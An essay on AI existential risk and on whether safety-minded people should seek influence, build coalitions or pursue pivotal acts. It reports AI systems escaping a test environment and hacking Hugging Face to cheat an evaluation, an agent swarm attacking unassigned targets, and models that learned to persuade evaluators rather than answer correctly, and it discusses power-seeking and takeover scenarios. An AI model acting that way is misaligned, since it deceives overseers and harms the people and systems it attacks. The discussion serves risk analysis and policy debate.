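# Reducing existential risk from AI: seeking influence or building broad coalitions

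## Existential risk from AI and the ways to influence it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. Academic work on the subject goes back to the early 2000s. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were publishing essays about it, and members of the US Congress were calling for closer oversight of those companies.

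People who take the risk seriously disagree about how to reduce it. Some try to influence how AI is built by running a leading company, helping their country stay ahead, or funding political campaigns. Others rely on broad alliances and binding law, or do work that requires no power over others.

### What counts as existential

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) gave the definition that most later writers start from: an existential risk threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom sorted such outcomes into four classes: humanity dies out; it survives but never reaches the technological level open to it; it reaches that level in a way that is irreparably bad, which he called flawed realization; or it reaches that level in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

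Existential risk covers more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that analysts worry just as much about some outcomes that people would survive, such as a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Philosophers dispute how bad extinction would be, partly because they disagree about whether people who will never be born can lose anything. Someone who doubts that they can may still regard that regime as a catastrophe of the same order. Nobody living shortly after such a takeover could be certain that it would last, so judgements about existential risk are judgements of probability.

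Some people will consider drastic measures because the stakes are so large. Bostrom supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. On those figures, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that a possible future life counts as much as a present one, which many philosophers reject. Concern about AI does not require that assumption, because a catastrophe within the next few decades would harm people who are already alive.

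### Three routes to catastrophe

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. A misaligned system tends to act against those intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. A model may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

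Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) tries to set out every step by which AI could end human control. It argues that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with an accurate picture of what power would do for them. People will also have strong incentives to build such systems. Making ones that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than making ones that merely look good enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument depends on power being useful for almost any aim. Unlike nuclear contamination, a capable agent with the wrong objective would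 work against the people trying to stop it.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022, and described the first figure as highly unstable. He also concedes that the popular analogy between humans facing smarter machines and chimpanzees facing humans has a weakness, since people shape the systems they train, whereas chimpanzees never steered human evolution.

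The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape human control. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* recounts that during 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the rival company Anthropic, describes a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He accepts that the damage was minimal but fears that an equally misaligned, more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident supports the middle of Carlsmith's chain, where deployed systems act against their makers'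 wishes, but is much weaker evidence for the last steps, where the damage becomes permanent.

**Deliberate misuse.** An AI system can also do great harm by following instructions, and biological weapons are the main worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It adds that it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, warned in April 2026 that frontier models are lowering the expertise such misuse requires. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyberattacks because the attacker has a strong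 advantage over the defender. An attack could kill millions without being an existential catastrophe. To be one, it would have to kill everyone or, as in one of Greaves's examples, leave the survivors at subsistence level in a world where advanced civilisation never returns.

**Seizure of power by a few people.** Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei warns that an automated drone army would not refuse, and that AI surveillance could expose every citizen's private life. A small group might use such tools to take over a state in an AI-enabled coup. Companies could do something similar; Amodei cites the East India Company, which took on some functions of a state. If the new rulers could never be removed, the result would fit Bostrom's class of flawed realization. Progress on alignment does not protect against this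 risk and may make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system obeys whoever commands it.

### Who can change the outcome

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, decide when to start training a model, which tests it must pass, how to protect it from theft and who may use it. Some of these decisions are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Companies can also change the timing of their work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January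 2027 and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research into the capabilities of the next.

Governments can require tests, block a release, restrict exports and negotiate with other governments. They can also settle for promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and put a board committee in charge of the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes clear that no court can enforce these commitments, although the accord allows that its terms may one day become law.

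Nvidia's signature stands out because the company is important as a supplier to others. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, so companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment affect who can compete by choosing their customers. Governments limit that choice through export controls. Amodei considers US controls on sales to China a major reason for the American lead.

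Funders decide how much computing power a company can afford and how much delay it can survive. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Critics and researchers also receive funding, sometimes from the same people who invest in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic and also helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at the University of Cambridge.

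Researchers invent the methods for aligning and testing models, and those on a company's staff can object, resign or talk to the press. More than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for a report, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Voters act more slowly, through the people they elect. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and after the Axios report Democratic representative Greg Casar urged the party to make oversight of AI companies a priority.

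### What influence is

Influence is the ability to change how AI is built or used, through control, money, office, expertise or persuasion. Arguments about influence often conflate having power, seeking it, needing it and dominating others.

A person can have power over AI without having sought it for that purpose. Any US president has a great deal because of the office. Seeking power means acting to get more of it, which even someone with almost none can do. For example, the founder of a small AI company seeks power by raising money to catch up with the leading companies. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "structural power-seeking" for a tendency to act in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive.

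A plan needs power to the extent that it would fail without it. In Amodei's "race to the top", a company competes in a way that leads rivals to copy its safer practices. Amodei says this works best for the leading company but still works, less strongly, for one that is behind. A scientist needs no power to publish a better test for deception in AI models, but the test has no effect until someone with power over a model uses it.

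Domination is the ability to overrule others whether or not they agree, and most influence falls far short of that. Even if no company should rule the world, whether a careful person should work at one is a separate question. Similarly, the need for somebody to hold power over AI does not mean that any particular person should seek it.

### Two questions that sort the strategies

An approach that needs consent from fewer others tends to require the actor to hold more control, because an actor who cannot get agreement must be able to proceed without it.

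The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* requires the consent of more parties at each step, and any of them can refuse. Amodei first proposes that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic could commit to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, some of which would require government support. The last step is an understanding between democratic and authoritarian governments. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

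| Family of strategy | Control the actor must hold | Who else must consent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a decisive lead | Enough to overrule every rival | Few people outside the leading company or state | A government tries to build superintelligent AI before any other country |
| Influence inside an AI company | Control of one company's decisions | Its board, investors and staff | Anthropic delays the training of a model |
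| Laws and international agreements | Little for the advocates; the state enforces | A majority of legislators, or other governments | A law requires outside tests before a frontier model's release |
| Broad coalitions | Little for any single member | Many groups, each for its own reasons | Trade unions worried about jobs and researchers worried about extinction support the same bill |
| Work that needs no power | None | Nobody, until someone adopts the results | A scientist publishes a way to detect deception in models |

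Trump made the case for a lead at the signing of the accord, saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," IANS reported. Some writers on AI safety have imagined a lead ending in a pivotal act, a single step that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI.

The families overlap. A coalition that campaigns for a testing law is seeking power over policy, and if it succeeds, the law will bind companies that opposed it. Anthropic builds frontier models, helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and has promised substantial money for its own legislative proposals, so it belongs in at least two rows of the table. Amodei also wants democracies to form a coalition that denies advanced chips to their adversaries. Members would join by consent and keep authority over their own affairs, while countries outside the coalition would have no say.

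### The position in December 2026

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, according to an Axios report summarised by Daily Sabah. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Amodei says AI progress began to accelerate sharply in the summer of 2026, mostly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human help, has not arrived. Some insiders in the Axios report believe that the problems with the strongest unreleased models can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Congress can take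 years to pass a law. Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave their people exposed.

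## The argument that careful people need influence

Anthropic trains frontier models even though it considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, it calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it wants safety-focused developers at the frontier rather than people who care less about safety. Some of the people most worried about AI have joined the company, among them Joe Carlsmith. Others reason in a similar way when they advise a government or pay for a candidate's campaign. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

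1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever careful people do.
2. The choices of those who build it decide much of the risk.
3. The people who would otherwise make those choices are less careful.
4. Careful people can win influence over those choices and keep it.
5. They will use that influence well.
6. The good they do with it outweighs the harm they do in getting it.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

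Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the claim of inevitability that July in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He disagrees with the common view among people who worry about AI that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to go slower but none dares to do so alone. He thinks too many developers either do not believe in the risks or are willing to run them. If Anthropic dropped out, he argues, they would welcome the better odds of winning and the easier recruiting. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, since others would take over the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky acknowledges that he is not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president.

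In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already argued against the idea that somebody always builds a valuable technology. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, though they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

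These cases show that people can leave a useful technology alone for decades. They are weaker evidence that people could do the same with AI, because cloning never seemed likely to give whoever went first a lasting lead over every rival. Nor did any company raise $81 billion to pursue cloning, as Anthropic did for AI in its share sale.

Grace also doubts that AI development is an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each own ten units of wealth and choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Building is then always the better choice. But suppose that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying what both players own. The expected payoffs to the first player become:

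| | Second player stays out | Second player builds |
|---|---|---|
| First player stays out | 0 | −10 |
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. Under the same rules, if the probability of disaster is *d*, building alone returns 9 − 20*d*, against 0 for staying out. Building when the other player builds returns −1 − 10*d*, against −10 for staying out. So a player should always build if *d* is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the other in between. Grace warns that the numbers are made up, and human extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a project.

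A player's actions depend on how dangerous it believes AI is. A developer who puts *d* at 2% will race even if the true figure is 95%, and Karnofsky thinks the field has several developers of roughly that kind. Grace is more hopeful about changing minds. Almost nobody eats sand, because people know it is bad for them, and no treaty was needed. If AI is as dangerous as she fears, spreading good information could achieve much of what an agreement would.

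She guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Events have since tested part of that guess. Amodei believes slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown, and his main rivals backed him. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Anthropic then delayed a training run by at least six weeks. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

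Restraint has become respectable but has not yet slowed the field much. That record supports the modest inevitability claim that somebody will probably build powerful AI within years unless governments intervene, but not the stronger claim that nobody can affect the date. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well. Grace similarly disagrees with people who treat any temporary delay as worthless, because a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year in which politics, public opinion and safety research can change.

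Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what people in his position say, because legislators have less reason to propose one if a leading developer tells them it cannot work.

### How much the builders decide

AI developers' choices clearly affect some of the risk. Amodei points to the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon, how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built systems may also help defend against badly built ones.

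Grace is sceptical of this argument. The usual argument for AI risk is that superhuman agents will have unacceptable values and act on them. If that is right, the attitudes of the people who switch them on hardly matter. She suspects that people overrate the benefit of having somebody with their own values in charge, though she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try". Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes developers can build AI safely.

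A company's care makes the most difference if safety is achievable but takes time or money that some developers would not spend. It would not change the outcome if alignment were so hard that careful companies failed too, or so easy that careless ones succeeded. Karnofsky expects alignment to fall roughly between those extremes. He thinks relatively simple measures could get useful work out of AI systems of about human level, and that a few months of such work might amount to millions of person-years of research before anything more dangerous arrives.

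### Who would do it otherwise

Replaceability is the question of what would happen if someone else took your place. In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with small children who badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, another chemist will do the same research with more enthusiasm. Williams used the case to argue that George should not decide only by comparing the two outcomes, because what the other chemist does is not George's own doing, even if George could have prevented it.

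The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) gives the comparison more weight, arguing that every moral theory should treat making a difference as important and that it is often the dominant consideration in choosing a career.

The difference is harder to work out than George's case suggests. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the replacement would have been doing something else, so another person has to fill that gap, and so on down a chain. When a safety researcher turns down a job at a frontier AI company, the company might hire someone from a competitor, which slows the competitor, or someone from a university group studying deception in models, which ends useful work.

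Todd and MacAskill helped found 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that first promoted the idea of replaceability and then retreated from it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) cautions that nobody can be confident that being replaceable makes their impact small without a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had done for doctors. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. The person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, and so that each recruit adds to the total work done.

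Replaceability reduces the benefits of taking a job as well as the harms. If someone else would have sped up the race anyway, someone else might also have written the safety policy. A developer that claims to do great good and little harm must therefore believe that its replacement would have moved about as fast but with less care.

Karnofsky suspects that some people in the industry would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. But Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, so concern extends well beyond one company. Outlook India reports that when Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, the head of OpenAI quickly promised the same. OpenAI may never have been as careless as the argument requires, or Anthropic's example may have changed its behaviour.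 Telling which would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

### Getting influence and using it well

A careful developer must attract money, staff and customers as successfully as its rivals. By 2025, Karnofsky thought Anthropic was managing to do this while still putting safety first, though he says he had not been sure a few years earlier that a company could. He warned that this might not last.

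Amodei describes how a company in that position can affect others. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Karnofsky also hopes that a frontier company will develop safety measures that take so little money and effort that competitors have little reason to refuse them. Both mechanisms suit measures that demand little, but neither gives a competitor much reason to accept one that would make it lose the lead. Karnofsky sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy that binds everyone.

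Keeping influence can change the people who hold it. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues may lead employees to take the risks less seriously, and that pay which rewards long service makes it harder to leave. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. If people who decide the work is too dangerous leave, those who remain will tend to find the danger acceptable.

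Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe. Mowshowitz sees no stated reason to think Amodei would discover this in time and then act on it. The delay to Anthropic's next model is some evidence of restraint, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, and a delay helps competitors catch up or pull ahead. But a company that will accept a six-week delay might still refuse to abandon its main business, and critics already accuse Anthropic of retreating from earlier commitments.

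### The break-even chance

Trying to gain influence can add to the risk. Amodei accepts that a race to the top works best from the lead, and that taking the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because it encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices, and he considers even the best current practices inadequate. However, the harm from acceleration is uncertain. 80,000 Hours notes that a slowdown now could let computing power accumulate and make later progress more abrupt.

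To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a careful developer's entry adds 2 percentage points to the probability of existential catastrophe by speeding up the race. If the developer comes to shape the field, which has probability *p*, it removes 8 points. The expected change in risk is then 2 − 8*p* points, so entry lowers the expected risk only if *p* is above 25%.

| Chance of shaping the field | Risk added | Expected risk removed | Net change |
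|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.4 points more risk |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | None |
| 30% | 2.0 points | 2.4 points | 0.4 points less risk |

If the catastrophe is extinction, 0.4 of a percentage point corresponds to an expected 32 million deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Whether those deaths are caused or prevented depends on whether *p* is 20% or 30%, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

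Honest people disagree about whether careful companies can shape the field by entering it, partly because there is only one AI industry, so nobody can count how often such companies succeed. They also mean different things by success. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's policy influenced the others. People who think such frameworks will restrain companies in a crisis may count that as success, but people who expect companies to rewrite them under pressure will not. Those who can best see a company's influence often work there or own its shares, while outside critics have to guess at decisions made in private.

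*p* is the chance of both winning influence and using it well. For a developer with a 40% chance of winning influence and a 60% chance of using it well, *p* is 24%, just below break-even. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that influence used badly does no further harm. The other inputs matter as much. If entry adds 3 points rather than 2, the break-even chance rises to 37.5%. If another careful company would have done half of the good anyway, entry removes only 4 points and the developer needs a 50% chance of success.

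Trying to win may not be the best use of a careful developer's effort. In one of Grace's models, a rival works only on capabilities. The careful side starts with an even chance of being first, but loses all of it if it works only on safety. Its safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself. Even though unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom in this model, the careful side does best by working only on safety, because a rival's victory with some safety is better than its own victory with very little. The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace stresses that such models are sensitive to their assumptions.

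### Three different conclusions

People use these premises to support conclusions of very different strength.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Influence is useful | Builders' choices matter (2), a careful holder would choose better than the alternative (3), and would use the influence well (5). If the influence is also worth seeking, careful people must be able to get it (4) at an acceptable cost (6). |
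| Influence is necessary | AI will come (1), its builders' choices are decisive (2), and nothing else would make the other builders careful enough (a stronger form of 3). |
| This particular group must have it | All six premises, applied to that group, and a further claim that nobody else could do the job as well. |

Influence would be useful even if dangerous AI were not inevitable, because a careful minister or company head could help governments prevent it. The claim that influence is necessary does not depend on whether careful people can win it, because something can be necessary but unattainable.

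The claim that careful people need influence is hard to defend if influence means control of a frontier company. Karnofsky gives humanity roughly even odds of coming through even if it remains reckless, so such control can't be strictly necessary. He also describes a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, in which protesters with no position inside food companies got them to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. He estimates that companies have honoured about half or more of these pledges. Karnofsky offers the campaign as a partial model for AI, but cautions that it worked because the changes were cheap. If influence includes this kind of persuasion, the claim is much more plausible but also much less informative. When the default outcome is bad, someone must change what AI developers do, but that person could be a voter or a scientist.

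The claim that one particular group must have influence requires the most support and is also the easiest to misuse, because any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can apply it to itself. If each entrant in the illustrative example added 2 points of risk, four of them would add 8 points, as much as one successful developer removes. A company that reasons this way therefore has to consider how many others are doing the same.

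### The power behind a ban

Some people reject the whole bet and want governments to prohibit dangerous AI. A defender of influence can reply that a ban also needs someone with enough power to enforce it. Grace's examples partly answer this, since most people refrain from many things without a central enforcer. But even her examples include compulsion, as when the authorities in China imprisoned someone for using gene editing on babies. Disapproval had kept almost everyone else away from such work, but with AI a single exception could cause the catastrophe, so a ban would need strong enforcement, probably in several countries.

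Supporters of a ban therefore need someone to have the power to enforce it, but they do not need to hold that power themselves. They can ask a legislature to give it to a regulator, subject to courts and to voters who can change the law. The head of a company, by contrast, gets authority over a model from the company's owners and directors, and most of the people at risk have no vote. Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He opposes a general halt, but he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He and the supporters of a ban both want the state to have the power to block models, but they disagree about when it should use that power and how much authority to leave with companies until then.

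## Seeking a decisive lead

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want one actor to get far enough ahead to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. The actor might be an AI project that uses its own model to do this, or it might be a state or an alliance of states. Either would need much more power than any AI company has today, and would use it on people who never agreed to the plan.

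### How large the lead would have to be

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overrule everyone else. Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and an online reading group soon argued over whether anyone had ever had one. In the group's discussion, Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant suggested that the United States had one just after it built the atomic bomb, because it might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and making more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany. Grace added that even if a whole country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found it hard.

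Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw little reason to expect a decisive advantage from AI unless its capabilities jumped quickly and took most of the world by surprise. If AI made a company's billion-dollar project 1,000 times as productive, the project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. Budgets have grown since then, and a company with the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale would need only about a 120-fold increase to reach the same size. But a larger budget does not remove the risk that others will seize a dominant company's assets by force, which Christiano thought more likely than the company stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

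Most writers imagine a project using its own powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, a single step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The idea is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines the term more broadly as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

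The entry defines the term narrowly because researchers may be tempted to stretch it to cover whatever they already want to work on. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not. One candidate is to copy fifty researchers into a computer and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do half a million person-years of work in a year. The entry lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that would not be pivotal. That judgement has held up so far, since the same companies kept competing to build more capable models after Anthropic's proof in November 2026.

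### Why Yudkowsky rejected milder acts

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that humanity will survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, only if somebody carries out a pivotal act. The chips that train AI are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers hold back, weaker ones will gain that ability later. Building a harmless AI therefore does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is harmless too, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

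The leading project must therefore use its AI to stop the others while there are still few of them. Yudkowsky's usual example of such a "pivotal act" is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable and he wanted an example he could disown.

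He also argues that no mild act would work. A chatbot that explains science on social media would be safe but would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. People can't stop dangerous AI without the help of a powerful one, because opponents of roughly equal strength stand in the way. The project therefore needs an AI that can do things its makers could not work out, and an AI that capable is dangerous unless they have aligned it well. The makers could not learn by trial and error either, since people would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs.

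Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which shows how bad he considers the alternative. Other people would probably object if they heard of such a project, because they would carry the risk without having had a say.

### Harm from the intention alone

Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) argues that a developer that plans to shut down other AGI projects by force does harm long before it can act on the plan. Critch, an AI researcher, does agree that unaligned AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI is built, somebody will probably build an unsafe one.

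Such a developer has to hire people who will tolerate its hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust outsiders, who will then stop cooperating. As the staff grows, they will also start to distrust each other, because a new colleague with ordinary opinions might defect from the plan. Some will leave for other companies and take their knowledge of the plan with them. Those companies will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will take more risks to get to AGI first. If the developer succeeds, it will feel pressure to use its AI before anyone can stop it. In a later post, Critch adds that the developer's chief executive should also worry, because staff who would break into other companies for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive.

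Critch wants humanity to have ways to shut down a runaway AI, such as non-nuclear devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI developers building them. He thinks companies will develop alarming capabilities before they reach AGI, and that they can demonstrate these capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

Much of this is a forecast about a kind of organisation that nobody has observed, since Critch says the leading companies of 2022 did not have such plans. His hope that evidence would persuade outsiders has partly come true. After the incidents of 2026, members of Congress called for closer oversight, and six companies signed the unenforceable White House accord.

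John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that demonstrations will be enough. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, despite frightening results and plenty of proposals for regulation. Wentworth thinks this should be an easier case than AI, because everyone understands plagues and no giant industry depends on the research. The United States paused its funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017, so a government can restrain itself for a while, but that is much less than a worldwide ban.

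Wentworth's main complaint is that Critch lists problems with acting alone but does not ask whether they are worse than the problem of getting every major government to act together. Wentworth believes that aiming to act alone makes a successful pivotal act more likely by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for how others would respond. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of preparation.

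Wentworth is right that a list of drawbacks cannot show which plan is better. But he gives no basis for his orders of magnitude, and the chance of carrying out the act is only part of the comparison. A project could carry out the act with an AI it wrongly believes is safe, and kill everyone.

Another objection is that after a pivotal act, every government would regard the project as an enemy and could attack it, then rebuild the chip factories. To survive, the project would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces, and it would in effect have to become a world government. Building such an AI safely might be no easier than solving alignment in full, whereas a pivotal act was supposed to require only a limited AI. Wentworth accepted that burning the existing GPUs would not be enough. He mentioned propaganda to keep governments friendly and tiny machines to keep destroying chips,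 but as illustrations, not realistic plans.

The project would also have little time to test its AI, decide whether to trust it and act, because the next company would probably be only months behind.

### Many steps by many actors

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, a series of steps by many actors that together reach the same result as a pivotal act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them under their own laws. Critch admits that the process would require a lot of difficult coordination, but he considers it safer because the world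 would change piece by piece and no single actor would alarm everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how alarming any adequate measure would be. Another reader asked what an emitter in the United States would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

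These questions show that a pivotal process may need as much force as a pivotal act, but it still matters who uses that force. A government that disables a data centre on its own territory under its own law is much less likely to start a war than a foreign company doing the same. Critch's approach also leaves room for several imperfect measures. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* compares AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence rather than one heroic intervention. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI, unlike a power plant, could try to get past those layers.

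MIRI has since moved towards persuading the public and governments. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI researchers drafted an international treaty later that year. A pivotal act requires an AI that its makers can control, and MIRI had lost hope that anyone would build one soon, so the change does not mean that it accepted Critch's argument about fear and distrust. Yudkowsky still accepts the use of force. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, but under a policy that governments had agreed on.

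### The unilateralist's curse

Some participants in the 2022 debate took a middle position, arguing that nobody should found an organisation to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team should go ahead if it finds that it can carry one out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives such a team a reason to hesitate.

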